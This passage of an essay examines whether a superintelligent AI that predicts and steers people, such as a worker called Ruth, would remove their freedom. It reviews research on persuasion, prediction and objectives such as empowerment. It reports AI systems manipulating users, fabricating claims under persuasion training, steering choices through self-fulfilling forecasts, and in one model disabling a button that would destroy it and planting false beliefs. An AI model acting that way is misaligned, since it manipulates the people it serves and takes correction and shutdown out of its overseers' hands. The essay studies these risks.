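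That conclusion is less secure than the percentages. One question meant to measure Bill's true self was whether he killed only because Dr Z wanted him to. People would naturally say no if Dr Z had done nothing, so the question may partly measure the manipulation itself. Björnsson's *Outsourcing the Deep Self* cites other researchers who think Sripada's statistical modelling is flawed or makes wrong predictions.

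An AI that arranged promotions would change people's situations more than their upbringing, and Phillips and Shaw studied a closer case in *Manipulating morality*. In their story, a government destroys its country's food supplies, and hungry workers raid a village and kill people. The government acts either by accident or to provoke the raid, and the workers don't know which. In a study of 78 people, average blame for the workers was 5.32 when the shortage was accidental and 4.35 when the government had planned the raid. In a study of 334 people, the government always wanted a raid, but the workers attacked either the village it had in mind or a different one. Participants blamed the workers slightly less for attacking the intended village (3.89) than for attacking the other one (4.27).

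Later studies by Phillips and Shaw suggest that people blamed the workers less partly because they thought a government with a plan had made the workers attack. How much people blamed the government didn't help explain why they blamed the workers less, so they don't seem to have been shifting a fixed amount of blame from the workers to the government.

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, studied the different things a manipulator does separately. They ran seven experiments with 480 people each, using stories in which one event leads a person to do something that causes a death. The table gives average ratings of that person's responsibility, from 1 to 7, in the six experiments that each added one feature of manipulation.

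| Feature added to the first event | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| A human causes it, not an animal or object | 2.77 | 2.75 |
| The human acts on purpose | 3.96 | 3.63 |
| The human foresees what the second person will do | 3.92 | 4.20 |
| The human intends the second person to do it | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| The human also intends the death, and alters the surroundings to cause it | 5.44 | 4.87 |
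| The human bypasses the second person's mind instead | 5.42 | 3.63 |

The ratings are higher in the last three rows partly because the second person kills deliberately in those cases. None of the first three features had a significant effect, so people did not excuse someone merely because another person had foreseen the action. Intending the result lowered the ratings somewhat, and bypassing, for example with a drug that makes a man desperate to kill, lowered them far more. When the manipulator worked through the surroundings in the last experiment, people held both parties highly responsible, rating the manipulator 5.90 and the person who killed 5.42. Apparently, most people don't think a choice belongs less to one person just because it also belongs to another.

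These results suggest that people would see Ruth's promotion as much less of a threat to her freedom than a drug, but the situations in the studies were very different from hers. The participants, recruited online, judged strangers who had killed someone for a human manipulator with bad aims. They might be more forgiving of a benevolent planner, or more disturbed by one because nobody could outwit it. Judging a stranger is also different from discovering that something arranged one's own life.

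Such experiments can show what a philosophical argument relies on. If people excuse Plum because the neuroscientists bypassed his mind, their reaction is not evidence that ordinary determinism would excuse him too. Nadelhoffer (2020) notes that researchers still disagree about which side ordinary people's intuitions favour, and a majority could be wrong about freedom anyway. An incompatibilist can ignore the surveys and rely on general arguments about causes beyond anyone's control. But, as Sripada observes, those arguments apply equally to people nobody has manipulated, so they give Ruth no special reason to resent the AI.

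## How far a superintelligence could predict and steer people

The argument that a superintelligence settles everything assumes that it can predict what people will do, but it could also steer them by responding to what they do. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, because it turns the heating up whenever the room gets cold. Similarly, an AI that aimed to keep Ruth at the hospital could watch her and respond whenever she seemed likely to leave. An AI could therefore determine every choice through prediction, control or both, and the two have different limits.

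### Chaos and the limits of prediction

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. Two situations that no instrument could tell apart today may look completely different in a few months. The weather behaves like this. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. An error that starts at size e grows after t days to

e × 2^(t/2)

and the forecast becomes useless once the error passes some tolerable size.

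If the AI measured the starting conditions a million times more precisely, the error would have to double 20 more times to reach the same size, because a million is about 2^20. That would take 40 days, so a two-week forecast would last nearly eight weeks. Another millionfold improvement would add only another 40 days. To see a whole year further ahead, the AI would have to measure about 10^55 times more precisely, and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. A more intelligent AI could build a better model of the weather, but it would still lack the measurements it needed.

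The two-day figure is only an assumption, and a human life has no single doubling time. Much of Ruth's life is quite stable. She likes boats and is bored by the hospital whatever the weather, but the weather may affect which day she visits the boatyard and whom she meets there. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain next 3 July can still say that July will be warmer than January. Similarly, the AI might know that Ruth will probably leave within two years without knowing the week.

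Chaos is a serious problem for an AI that tries to settle everything with one plan made in advance. It could not work out in January when Ruth should drink a glass of water in May, because too much would change in between. One participant in *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* suggested that chaos might make some problems of coordinating people too hard for any finite intelligence, even if a superintelligence could control politics fairly well.

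### Why control can succeed where prediction fails

Someone balancing a broom on their palm can keep it upright by moving their hand each time it starts to fall, even though they can't predict which way it will lean a minute from now.

Suppose the AI wants to keep something near a target, and deviations from the target double every two days. It can measure a deviation to within one unit, and it can tolerate ten. If it does nothing, a deviation of one unit will pass ten within a week, so it can't forecast much further ahead than that. But if it checks every two days and cancels the deviation it measures, at most one unit is left over, which grows to at most two before the next check, so the AI can stay within its tolerance for years.

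To do so, it has to notice deviations and correct them before they grow too large. If it checked only every eight days, the leftover unit could grow to 16 and exceed the limit. But an AI that was part of Ruth's daily life could check on her constantly. If an argument with her manager was going to make her want to resign in May, the AI could notice the argument and prompt the manager to apologise, without having predicted any of this in January.

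This kind of control also avoids the limit that simple rules place on an AI, because an AI that keeps intervening has new things to adjust every day. It can work even if the AI chooses not to predict individuals.

Correction works best on conditions that last, such as a job or an income. An AI could use it to keep Ruth working at the hospital for thirty years while leaving open what she said to her colleagues at lunch. But correction can't change an act that is already over, such as Ruth taking a drink three seconds later than the AI planned. To determine single acts, the AI has to predict them, though perhaps only a few seconds ahead, and be able to influence her in that time.

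### Forecasts that defeat themselves

The AI could predict a contrary Ruth, but it could not correctly tell her what she would do. If 1 stands for leaving the hospital and 0 for staying, she answers any announcement P by doing 1 − P, so a correct one would need

P = 1 − P

which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. A forecast that the AI kept to itself could still be right.

In 1960 the British physicist Donald MacKay made a related argument about people who aren't contrary. *Grice's "Indeterminacy"* (JLS, 2011) sets it out, following C. Tinker's article *God's Foreknowledge and Prophecy*. MacKay assumed that the brain physically represents everything a person believes. Suppose a scientist has a complete and correct description of Ruth's brain just before she decides. If she came to believe it, her brain would change and the description would be out of date. The scientist could instead write a description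 that would be correct if she believed it, but it would be incorrect if she didn't.

Ruth would be mistaken to believe the first description, and she would not be mistaken to reject the second. MacKay concluded that no prediction of her decision is both correct for her to believe and a mistake for her to reject. He thought this was enough to make her free, even if her brain was a mechanism.

The philosopher William Hasker objected to MacKay with the story of Osmo, who finds an ancient book that correctly describes his life so far and also describes his death in an aeroplane crash. Osmo tries to avoid the crash and fails. Hasker held that a person is free only if no such prediction could exist, even one that nobody knew about. MacKay replied that Hasker had confused what a person is rationally obliged to believe with what he is psychologically able to do.

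That reply may save MacKay's definition of freedom, but it does little to help Ruth. An AI that predicted she would accept a promotion could arrange one without asking her to believe anything. MacKay's argument limits what the AI can truthfully tell her about her decision, but the AI could still act on a forecast it kept private.

### When a public forecast can be right

Forecasts about crowds face a similar difficulty. Suppose 60% of voters will support a candidate if nobody publishes a poll, but some like to back the underdog. If a forecaster announces a share P, the candidate actually gets

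R(P) = 0.6 − 0.5 × (P − 0.5)

If the forecaster announces 60%, her share falls to 55%. If he announces 55% instead, she gets 57.5%, and if he announces 57.5%, she gets 56.25%. Each correction seems to need another. In *Reflexive Prediction*, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani described this regress as the original reason for thinking that correct public forecasts might be impossible.

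They and Herbert Simon had separately shown in 1954 that the regress doesn't rule out a correct forecast. In this example, the corrections converge on about 56.7%. If the forecaster announces that figure, the candidate gets that share of the vote.

Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a correct public forecast exists if the quantity is bounded and people's reaction to the forecast is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. Simon showed this for election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani showed it for the price of a commodity. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For an election, let P be the forecast share of votes and R(P) the actual share after the forecast is published. Because a share lies between 0 and 1, R(P) − P cannot be negative when P is 0 or positive when P is 1. If it changes without jumps, it must equal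 zero for some P, and that forecast is correct.

A single person can easily break the continuity condition. Suppose Ruth stays if the AI tells her she has at least a 50% chance of leaving, and otherwise leaves. Her actual chance of leaving drops from 100% to 0% when the announced chance reaches 50%, so no announced chance is correct. In a large electorate, different people change their minds at different points, so the vote total can change smoothly even if each voter's behaviour jumps.

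Palacio-Vera points out that finding a correct forecast in Grunberg and Modigliani's model, even when one exists, requires knowing the whole reaction R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

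A superintelligence might learn how people react much better than any economist. In some situations, it could also choose which forecast came true. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a busy road behave like hermits, and depositors in a bank run behave like trackers. If depositors fully believe the AI, there will be a run if it predicts one and calm if it predicts calm. The AI could therefore choose the outcome while saying only true things.

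Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can efficiently learn from results to make valid forecasts, even if people's reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes, as long as the outcomes are bounded and the forecaster may randomise. With Ruth, for example, the AI could announce 49% or 51% at random. She would leave after hearing 49% and stay after hearing 51%, so she would leave about half the time. The forecasts would look right on average under any test too coarse to separate 49% from 51%.

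Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be uninformative. Suppose people toss a coin to decide whether to change jobs if the AI gives them even odds, but do whatever it predicts with certainty. If the AI gives everyone even odds, about half will change jobs, as forecast, but the forecast won't indicate which half. The AI could instead predict each person's choice with certainty and be right every time. Developers who reward an AI for accurate forecasts may therefore be rewarding it for making people more predictable.

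### How well present AI persuades people

Some of the strongest evidence that present AI systems can steer people comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a position on British policy. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. They weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group talked to an AI about a non-political topic.

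The AI moved people's views by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The table shows how human persuaders compared.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had voted on which issues to argue and had spent about eight hours on paid research. Forty-three of the debaters returned for another eight hours of practice with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

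The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

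So the AI probably won by supplying more material, and there is little sign that it understood each person better than a debater could. Because people can read only so much, a superintelligence couldn't become a thousand times more persuasive just by writing a thousand times more. To determine every choice, it would need some other advantage, such as knowing which argument would work on Ruth, and these experiments don't show how large that advantage could be.

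In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control conversation, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Persuading people to give away pennies is very different from persuading them to change careers, but the result shows that the AI could affect what people did as well as what they said they believed.

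Most of the effect on people's views had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated their views again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effects on donations were no longer detectable either.

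A single conversation therefore leaves most people's opinions close to where they started. But an AI that wanted to keep someone's opinion in a certain place could talk to her again whenever it drifted back. Hackenburg and colleagues say future research should test whether repeated conversations sustain or add to the effect.

### How well researchers predict individuals

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 test of how well research teams could predict life outcomes. The teams received data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables for each, collected between a child's birth and age nine. They also saw six outcomes at age fifteen for half the families, including the child's school grades and whether the family had lost its home. They then had to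 predict the same outcomes for other families.

The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams and scored them by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

so perfect predictions would score 1, and guessing the average for everyone would score 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the squared errors were 20% smaller than those from guessing the average, which makes a typical error only about 11% smaller. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

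Many teams used machine-learning methods, but the choice of method made little difference. The teams tended to make poor predictions for the same families, particularly those with unusual outcomes. Perhaps the data left out whatever made these families different, or perhaps their lives depended on events that nobody could have foreseen. A superintelligence with more information would do better in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

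*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), published in *Nature*, introduced Centaur, a language model further trained on the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices. Its developers wanted it to predict human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. In one test involving economic games, Centaur predicted human responses with 64% accuracy. It was only 35% accurate for artificial players whose choices had matching statistics, which suggests that it had learned something about how people in particular behave.

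This evidence has limits. The journalist Whalen reports in the news site *The Debrief* that most of Centaur's training data came from educated people in industrialised Western countries. He also quotes Binz, one of Centaur's developers, as saying that other researchers still need to validate the model. A more basic limitation is that researchers choose the options in an experiment and can ask many people the same question. Ruth's options depend on what a hospital and a boatyard offer, and she may face this choice only once.

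An accuracy of 64% is also far too low to predict the course of a person's life. If an AI predicted each of twenty choices with that accuracy, and its errors were independent, it would get all twenty right about once in 7,500 attempts.

### From present systems to a superintelligence

The persuasion results show what AI can already do, so a superintelligence should be able to do at least as much. The prediction results don't set an upper limit on how well a superintelligence could predict people, because the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge had to rely mostly on survey answers that were six or more years old. An AI in Ruth's world might read her messages, know her health and see her employer's accounts, so it would know far more about her next month than any survey could reveal.

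A superintelligence could also intervene in people's lives. The teams' worst predictions included whether a child's main carer would lose a job. An AI that ran the employer wouldn't have to predict this from the carer's past, because it could decide whom to dismiss. Poor predictions by observers are therefore weak evidence about what an AI could bring about by intervening.

The success of AI persuaders doesn't show that a superintelligence could get anyone to do anything. Among people who began by opposing the position they discussed, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. The AI did much better, but it still failed to persuade slightly more than half of these people. The participants had also volunteered for paid conversations with a stranger, and people who would never agree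 to one might react differently.

### Shifting an average and fixing an act

An AI can be almost certain what a crowd will do while remaining very uncertain about each person in it. Suppose a million people are voting in a referendum, and 480,000 are in favour and 520,000 against. An AI that wants the proposal to pass talks to all the opponents, and each has an independent 5% chance of changing sides. About 26,000 will switch, give or take a few hundred, and the AI needs only 20,001. The proposal is therefore almost certain to pass, even though each opponent was 95% likely to vote as before.

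Determining every choice a person makes is much harder than steering the general course of events, which an AI could do despite many individual failures. If the AI had a 99.9% chance of getting its way in each of 1,000 independent choices, it would have only about a 37% chance of getting its way in all of them, and a single failure would mean it had not determined every choice.

Ruth could also try to make the AI's predictions fail by tossing a coin to decide between the hospital and the boatyard. If the AI couldn't predict or influence how the coin landed, it would not have selected the result. But it could respond afterwards. It might prompt the boatyard to withdraw its offer, or wait a year and tempt her back to the hospital with a better offer.

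Unpredictability best protects brief choices that leave nothing to correct, such as exactly when someone drinks a glass of water. Careers, marriages and government policies last for years, so an AI has time to notice when they depart from its goals and steer them back.

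## Whether an AI can be given the aim of leaving choices to people

An AI that could steer Ruth's career for thirty years would leave it alone only if its aims gave it a reason to. If its aim were simply to let people decide, the AI would still compare policies and follow the one that served this aim best, and people would choose differently under each policy. Its builders therefore need an aim that allows the AI to foresee Ruth's choice without picking a policy because of that choice.

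### Being content with a good enough outcome

Builders could try to create slack by making an AI that accepts any outcome that is good enough, instead of looking for the best one. The three policies the AI considered when Ruth got her job offer scored 70, 69 and 64. An AI that required only a score of at least 60 could accept all three, so it would have no reason to prefer one job to the other.

It would still have to choose a policy. Where Ruth worked would then depend on which acceptable policy it thought of first, or on chance if it picked at random. The best policy is also good enough, so an AI with this aim could behave exactly like a maximiser. If builders told it to make a score of 60 as likely as possible, it would be maximising again, and might control people closely to remove the last bit of risk.

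Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, use a method called soft maximising, in which the AI usually takes better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. The probability of each action is proportional to

2^(β × Q)

where Q is the action's score in bits and β sets how hard the AI maximises. Suppose there are two actions and one scores a bit more than the other. With β at 5, the AI takes the better one 32 times out of 33. With β at 1, it does so two times out of three. Heitzig and Potham chose this method to limit the damage if the score is wrong or leaves out something important. It makes the AI less predictable, but it doesn't give Ruth any more say.

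Slack therefore allows the AI to leave the choice to Ruth but does not ensure that it will. The AI also needs a rule for using the slack, such as doing nothing whenever doing nothing is good enough. Under that rule Ruth could take either job, but the AI would step in if she wanted a third job that scored 55, below the threshold of 60. Whoever set that threshold would therefore have limited which jobs she could choose.

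### Measuring how much a choice matters

Another approach is to reward the AI for giving people influence over what happens. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of such influence, which they called empowerment. If A is what a person does and S' is the state that results,

empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing A, of I(A; S')

A way of choosing A gives a probability to each possible action. I(A; S') is the mutual information between the action and the result:

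I(A; S') = H(S') − H(S' | A)

H is uncertainty, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a certain outcome has none. H(S' | A) is the uncertainty about the result that remains once the action is known. The difference between H(S') and H(S' | A) is how much someone would learn about the result by learning what the person did.

The measure gives different values for the two helpers in Yudkowsky's $250 example. Let S' be the person's final wealth. With the top-up, S' is the same whether the person works or idles, so H(S') is 0 and empowerment is 0 bits. With the flat gift, working and idling lead to different sums. When both actions are equally likely, H(S') is 1 bit and H(S' | A) is 0, so empowerment is 1 bit, the maximum for two actions.

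Taking the maximum is important when the AI predicts people well. If the AI is certain that Ruth will leave the hospital, the mutual information calculated from her actual behaviour is zero, however much her decision matters, because there is no uncertainty about what she will do. The maximum also covers ways of choosing that she won't use, so it measures what would happen if she acted differently. An AI can value this counterfactual dependence without caring which job she takes.

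The measure is crude, however. Empowerment would still be 1 bit if working added only one dollar. Ten independent yes-or-no choices about trivial things provide 10 bits, while a choice between two careers provides 1 bit. An AI that maximised bits could therefore take away Ruth's choice of career, give her two more trivial choices and treat this as an improvement. The result also depends on what S' includes, so somebody has to decide which differences count. If S' covers how people spend their days, they still have 1 bit even with the top-up, because working and idling are different ways to spend a day.

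### Helpers that don't know what people want

Empowerment appeals to engineers because a helper can increase it without being told what a person is trying to do. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *AvE* on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person trying to reach a particular square. A helper could move the blocks but was not told which square.

In one set of 100 trials, blocks surrounded the person on all four sides. Helpers that tried to infer the destination from the person's movements always succeeded when they had a list of two squares that included the destination. They succeeded 55% of the time when the list left it out, and 50% when they considered every square. When they failed, they had usually put a block on the destination, and the person then waited beside it, which gave the helper no further clues. A helper that maximised the person's empowerment always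 reached success, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the helper had the list that included the destination.

Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. Players shared the controls with a software copilot that couldn't see the flags. They landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that was also rewarded for empowerment. Real empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so the reward measured how widely the craft's final position varied across ten random simulated flights. Players rated their control higher with the second copilot, but the difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions.

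When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player, who wanted to land, and made the craft hover. Hovering kept empowerment high because a steady craft can still go to many places.

People often choose to give up options. They marry, take religious vows, or ask a casino to turn them away if they come back. An AI that maximised people's future options would have a reason to discourage these decisions. Suppose the boatyard would leave Ruth with four possible later careers (2 bits) and the hospital would leave her with eight (3 bits). An AI that aimed to maximise her later empowerment would favour the hospital, and might arrange the promotion to keep her there. Her choice of job would again affect which policy the AI followed, this time because the AI aimed to preserve her freedom.

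### The power to reach one's goals

Heitzig and Potham object that empowerment measures information, not the ability to get what one wants. Suppose Ruth picks one of two jobs, and 90% of the time the AI gives her the one she picked. Her empowerment is 0.53 bits. If the AI gives her the job she picked just 10% of the time, and the other job the rest of the time, her empowerment is still 0.53 bits, because one can predict the result from her choice just as well. She could then usually get the job she wanted by picking the other one, but only if she knew what the AI was doing.

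Their alternative considers every goal a person might have. For each one, the AI estimates C, the chance that the person would reach it if she tried, with less credit for goals that take longer. Ignoring the delay, and with the settings Heitzig and Potham favour, her power is

log2(the sum of C² over all possible goals)

If Ruth is sure to get whichever job she wants, her power is log2(1 + 1), or 1 bit. If she has a 90% chance, her power is 0.70 bits, and if she has a 10% chance, it is −5.6 bits.

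Because C depends on how people really behave, this AI would allow for their mistakes. An AI that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer people as many options as possible, but too long a list makes it harder to pick the right one. In a simple model, the best number of options is about e^b − 1, where b measures how reliably the person picks the option that suits her. With b at 3, the AI would offer about 19 options, and with b at 2, about six. The formula doesn't determine which options are on the list, since every goal in the model counts equally, but Ruth would care a great deal whether the boatyard was one of them.

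Heitzig and Potham expect such an AI to make binding promises about how it will respond to people, so that people can plan better. They also expect it to ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. If people make a mistake one time in ten and lose 1% of a goal's value for each step of delay, it would ask once and then obey. So it might delay Ruth's wedding slightly but would not prevent it.

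Heitzig and Potham also expect less welcome behaviour. In most versions of their model, the AI would let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, since people would permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham are not sure that these effects are undesirable, because they would occur only when they increased people's power as the AI measured it. Someone who worries about domination would be much more concerned about an AI that decided people were freer without a way to destroy it.

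The experimental evidence for this approach is slight. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a test of an earlier version of the measure. A simulated person stood behind a locked door in a small grid, and a robot learned to increase the person's power without knowing where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This is what a good helper should do, but the grid contained only one person, who had no reason to close off any options.

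### Helping one person at another's expense

With more than one person, increasing someone's options can reduce somebody else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and a helper in a grid of 25 squares with movable boxes. They trained some helpers to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and pursue it. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been beside a helper that acted at random. (They used the simulated people's actual behaviour instead of taking the maximum, and looked three steps ahead.)

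The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment, across 100 random layouts for each kind of helper.

| What the helper could do | Helper increased the user's empowerment | Helper pursued the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes beside it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes beside it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

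None of the helpers aimed to harm the bystander. In one layout, a helper stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In another, the bystander started in a corner, trapped by a box that the helper never moved because the user had no need to go there. Helpers that could freeze the bystander for three steps often did so when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-pursuing helpers treated the bystander's movements as a nuisance, whereas the others had already allowed for them when estimating the user's empowerment.

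More capable helpers did not always do more damage, and a helper's aim mattered most when the helper was most capable. This is mildly encouraging about a superintelligence with the right aim. But the worlds were tiny, and the simulated people in them never learned to get out of the helper's way or fight back.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the helper for the user's and the bystander's empowerment together. They looked at 106 layouts where the original helper had weakened the bystander. The new helper increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. They point out that there is no obviously correct way to weigh the two people against each other.

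Heitzig and Potham's AI would weigh them using a number, ξ. Suppose the AI could take away one person's last yes-or-no choice and give more power to k other people who have one bit each. No gain to them could justify this if

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

When ξ is 1, the rule protects the person against gains to one other person. To protect her against gains to everyone else on Earth, ξ would have to be about 33. An AI with a setting that high would do almost anything for the person with the least power, even if everyone else gained very little from it. Builders would have to pick a value, and their choice would settle a question about fairness that people have argued over for centuries.

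### Giving the AI no credit for influencing people

An AI could also leave people's choices alone if it gained nothing by changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed a way to arrange this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to damage by deliberate interference, such as people's preferences and political beliefs. An AI with a path-specific objective gets credit for the results of its actions, except those it achieves by changing something delicate.

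In their simplest example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path beside a river gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary maximiser pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. With a path-specific objective, the robot evaluates each plan as if the person would stay where they were. Pushing achieves nothing by that evaluation, so the robot takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path, because it still responds to what has happened.

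The same idea can be written in the terms of the argument from policies. Let d be a default policy, such as doing nothing. Instead of maximising V(outcome(p, h(p))), the AI would follow

q = the policy p that maximises V(outcome(p, h(d)))

so it would evaluate every policy as if people would do what they would have done under the default. Suppose the AI preferred Ruth to stay at the hospital, which made the promotion its best policy under the old formula. With the new formula, the AI would evaluate the promotion as if she left anyway. It would see only the trouble of arranging it, and would do nothing. It could still predict perfectly that the promotion would keep her, but the prediction would no longer affect its decision.

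This is the most direct answer to the claim that an AI with enough foresight must select everything. The AI still maximises, but not over what people choose. The answer depends on a suitable default, though. An AI that heats Ruth's kitchen and runs the railways has no policy that counts as doing nothing, and people would make different choices under each possible default. If the AI picked the default itself, it could pick one under which Ruth stayed. Its builders would therefore have to set the default without reference to her, perhaps by a general rule.

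Ignoring people's reactions can also be dangerous. Suppose an AI is comparing two road designs and knows that drivers would speed on the wider one. If it evaluates both designs as if people would drive as they do now, it may choose the wider road and cause more deaths. A competent engineer would account for the speeding. The same method would lead an AI teacher to undervalue teaching, because it would get no credit for changing what its pupils believed.

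An AI with no reason to influence people may still influence them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method, path-specific objectives, on a simulated service that recommends articles to ten types of user. The researchers assumed that users become more interested in whatever topics they see. An ordinary system gradually made its users' tastes more predictable. With path-specific objectives, tastes changed more slowly and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. But tastes changed somewhat even when the service recommended articles at random. The method keeps people safe only if their preferences are stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues think political beliefs might be fairly stable because people hear from many sides. That would be less true if one AI supplied most of what people heard.

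### Aims the AI can alter

Another problem is that an AI told simply to do what people want can change what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If an AI shows him one, he counts it as a loss of 100, but he becomes a believer and values each later one at 100. An AI that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment and maximises the total will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. They also prove a more general result for simple cases where a person's preferences can change once and not change back. If the person would be more satisfied on average after the change than the AI could ever make them without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about.

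Making the AI more short-sighted doesn't reliably stop it from influencing people, because some kinds of influence work immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a reader's attention today and loses their trust later, so a system that ignores the future is the most likely to use it.

The AI could instead act on a person's original preferences. This would protect Bob if he started out sceptical, but if he started out as a believer, the AI would pull him back whenever he had doubts. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate being one. An AI that acted on his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he was.

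They compare eight ways to choose which preferences should count and find faults in all of them. CEV belongs to a group that treats one set of preferences as correct, so somebody has to decide which set. They place the method of Farquhar and colleagues among those that rely on the preferences people would have had without the AI. An AI using such a method would not try to help people's values improve beyond what would have happened anyway, and it could still push Derek into poetry.

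The most cautious rule allows the AI to act only if the person would prefer the action to inaction under every set of preferences they might come to have. In Bob's case, the rule allows only inaction. Under this rule, an AI might never tell Ruth about the vacancy at the boatyard, because she might become someone who wished it had kept quiet. The rule would keep the AI from steering her, but she would lose an option she would probably have wanted. Carroll and colleagues don't think a perfect rule exists, but they remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

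Newer work on language models suggests that the problem is practical. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that training models only on how much they change people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including making things up. The reward did not distinguish honest methods from dishonest ones. Telling the models which strategies to use, starting from better models and rewarding acceptable methods made them both better behaved and more persuasive. These results are encouraging about lying, but an honest and highly persuasive AI could still steer people.

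Instructions can have a similar effect to training. In *CogManip* (2026), researchers told AI assistants to prioritise goals such as steering the user towards a particular option or making the user more dependent. DeepSeek-V3.2 turned to emotional tactics that weakened users' resistance, while GPT-5.4 hardly changed. So the tendency to manipulate is not inevitable, though neither model had anything like a superintelligence's ability to find tactics researchers wouldn't recognise.

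People can also push back against an algorithm by changing how they respond to it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models users whose impulses conflict with their real interests, and an algorithm that seeks their attention. A user can teach the algorithm to serve her real interests, but only if she looks far enough ahead when deciding what to click on. This puts the burden on the user, and a superintelligence could look much further ahead than she could.

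### Choice as one good among several

Builders might ask an AI to value choice alongside other things. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed such an aim in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004). He first considered an AI that would maximise happiness and growth, defining growth as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He concluded that it would probably not keep humans around, since they are far from maximally happy and are "basically begging to be transcended". So he added choice as a third aim and called the result Voluntary Joyous Growth. People could then choose to be unhappy or to stagnate.

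Goertzel's AI would weigh choice against happiness and growth, so a large enough gain in either could justify overriding someone. When two people's wishes conflicted, the AI would side with whoever's choice led to more happiness and growth overall. Suppose Ruth and her brother both want to live in their late father's house. The AI would compare the two futures and give the house to whoever's future ranked higher. Since most important choices affect other people, the AI would settle many of them this way. Goertzel preferred this approach to the main alternative he saw, an AI dictator that kept the peace by preventing anyone from developing dangerous technology, but he thought both needed much more research.

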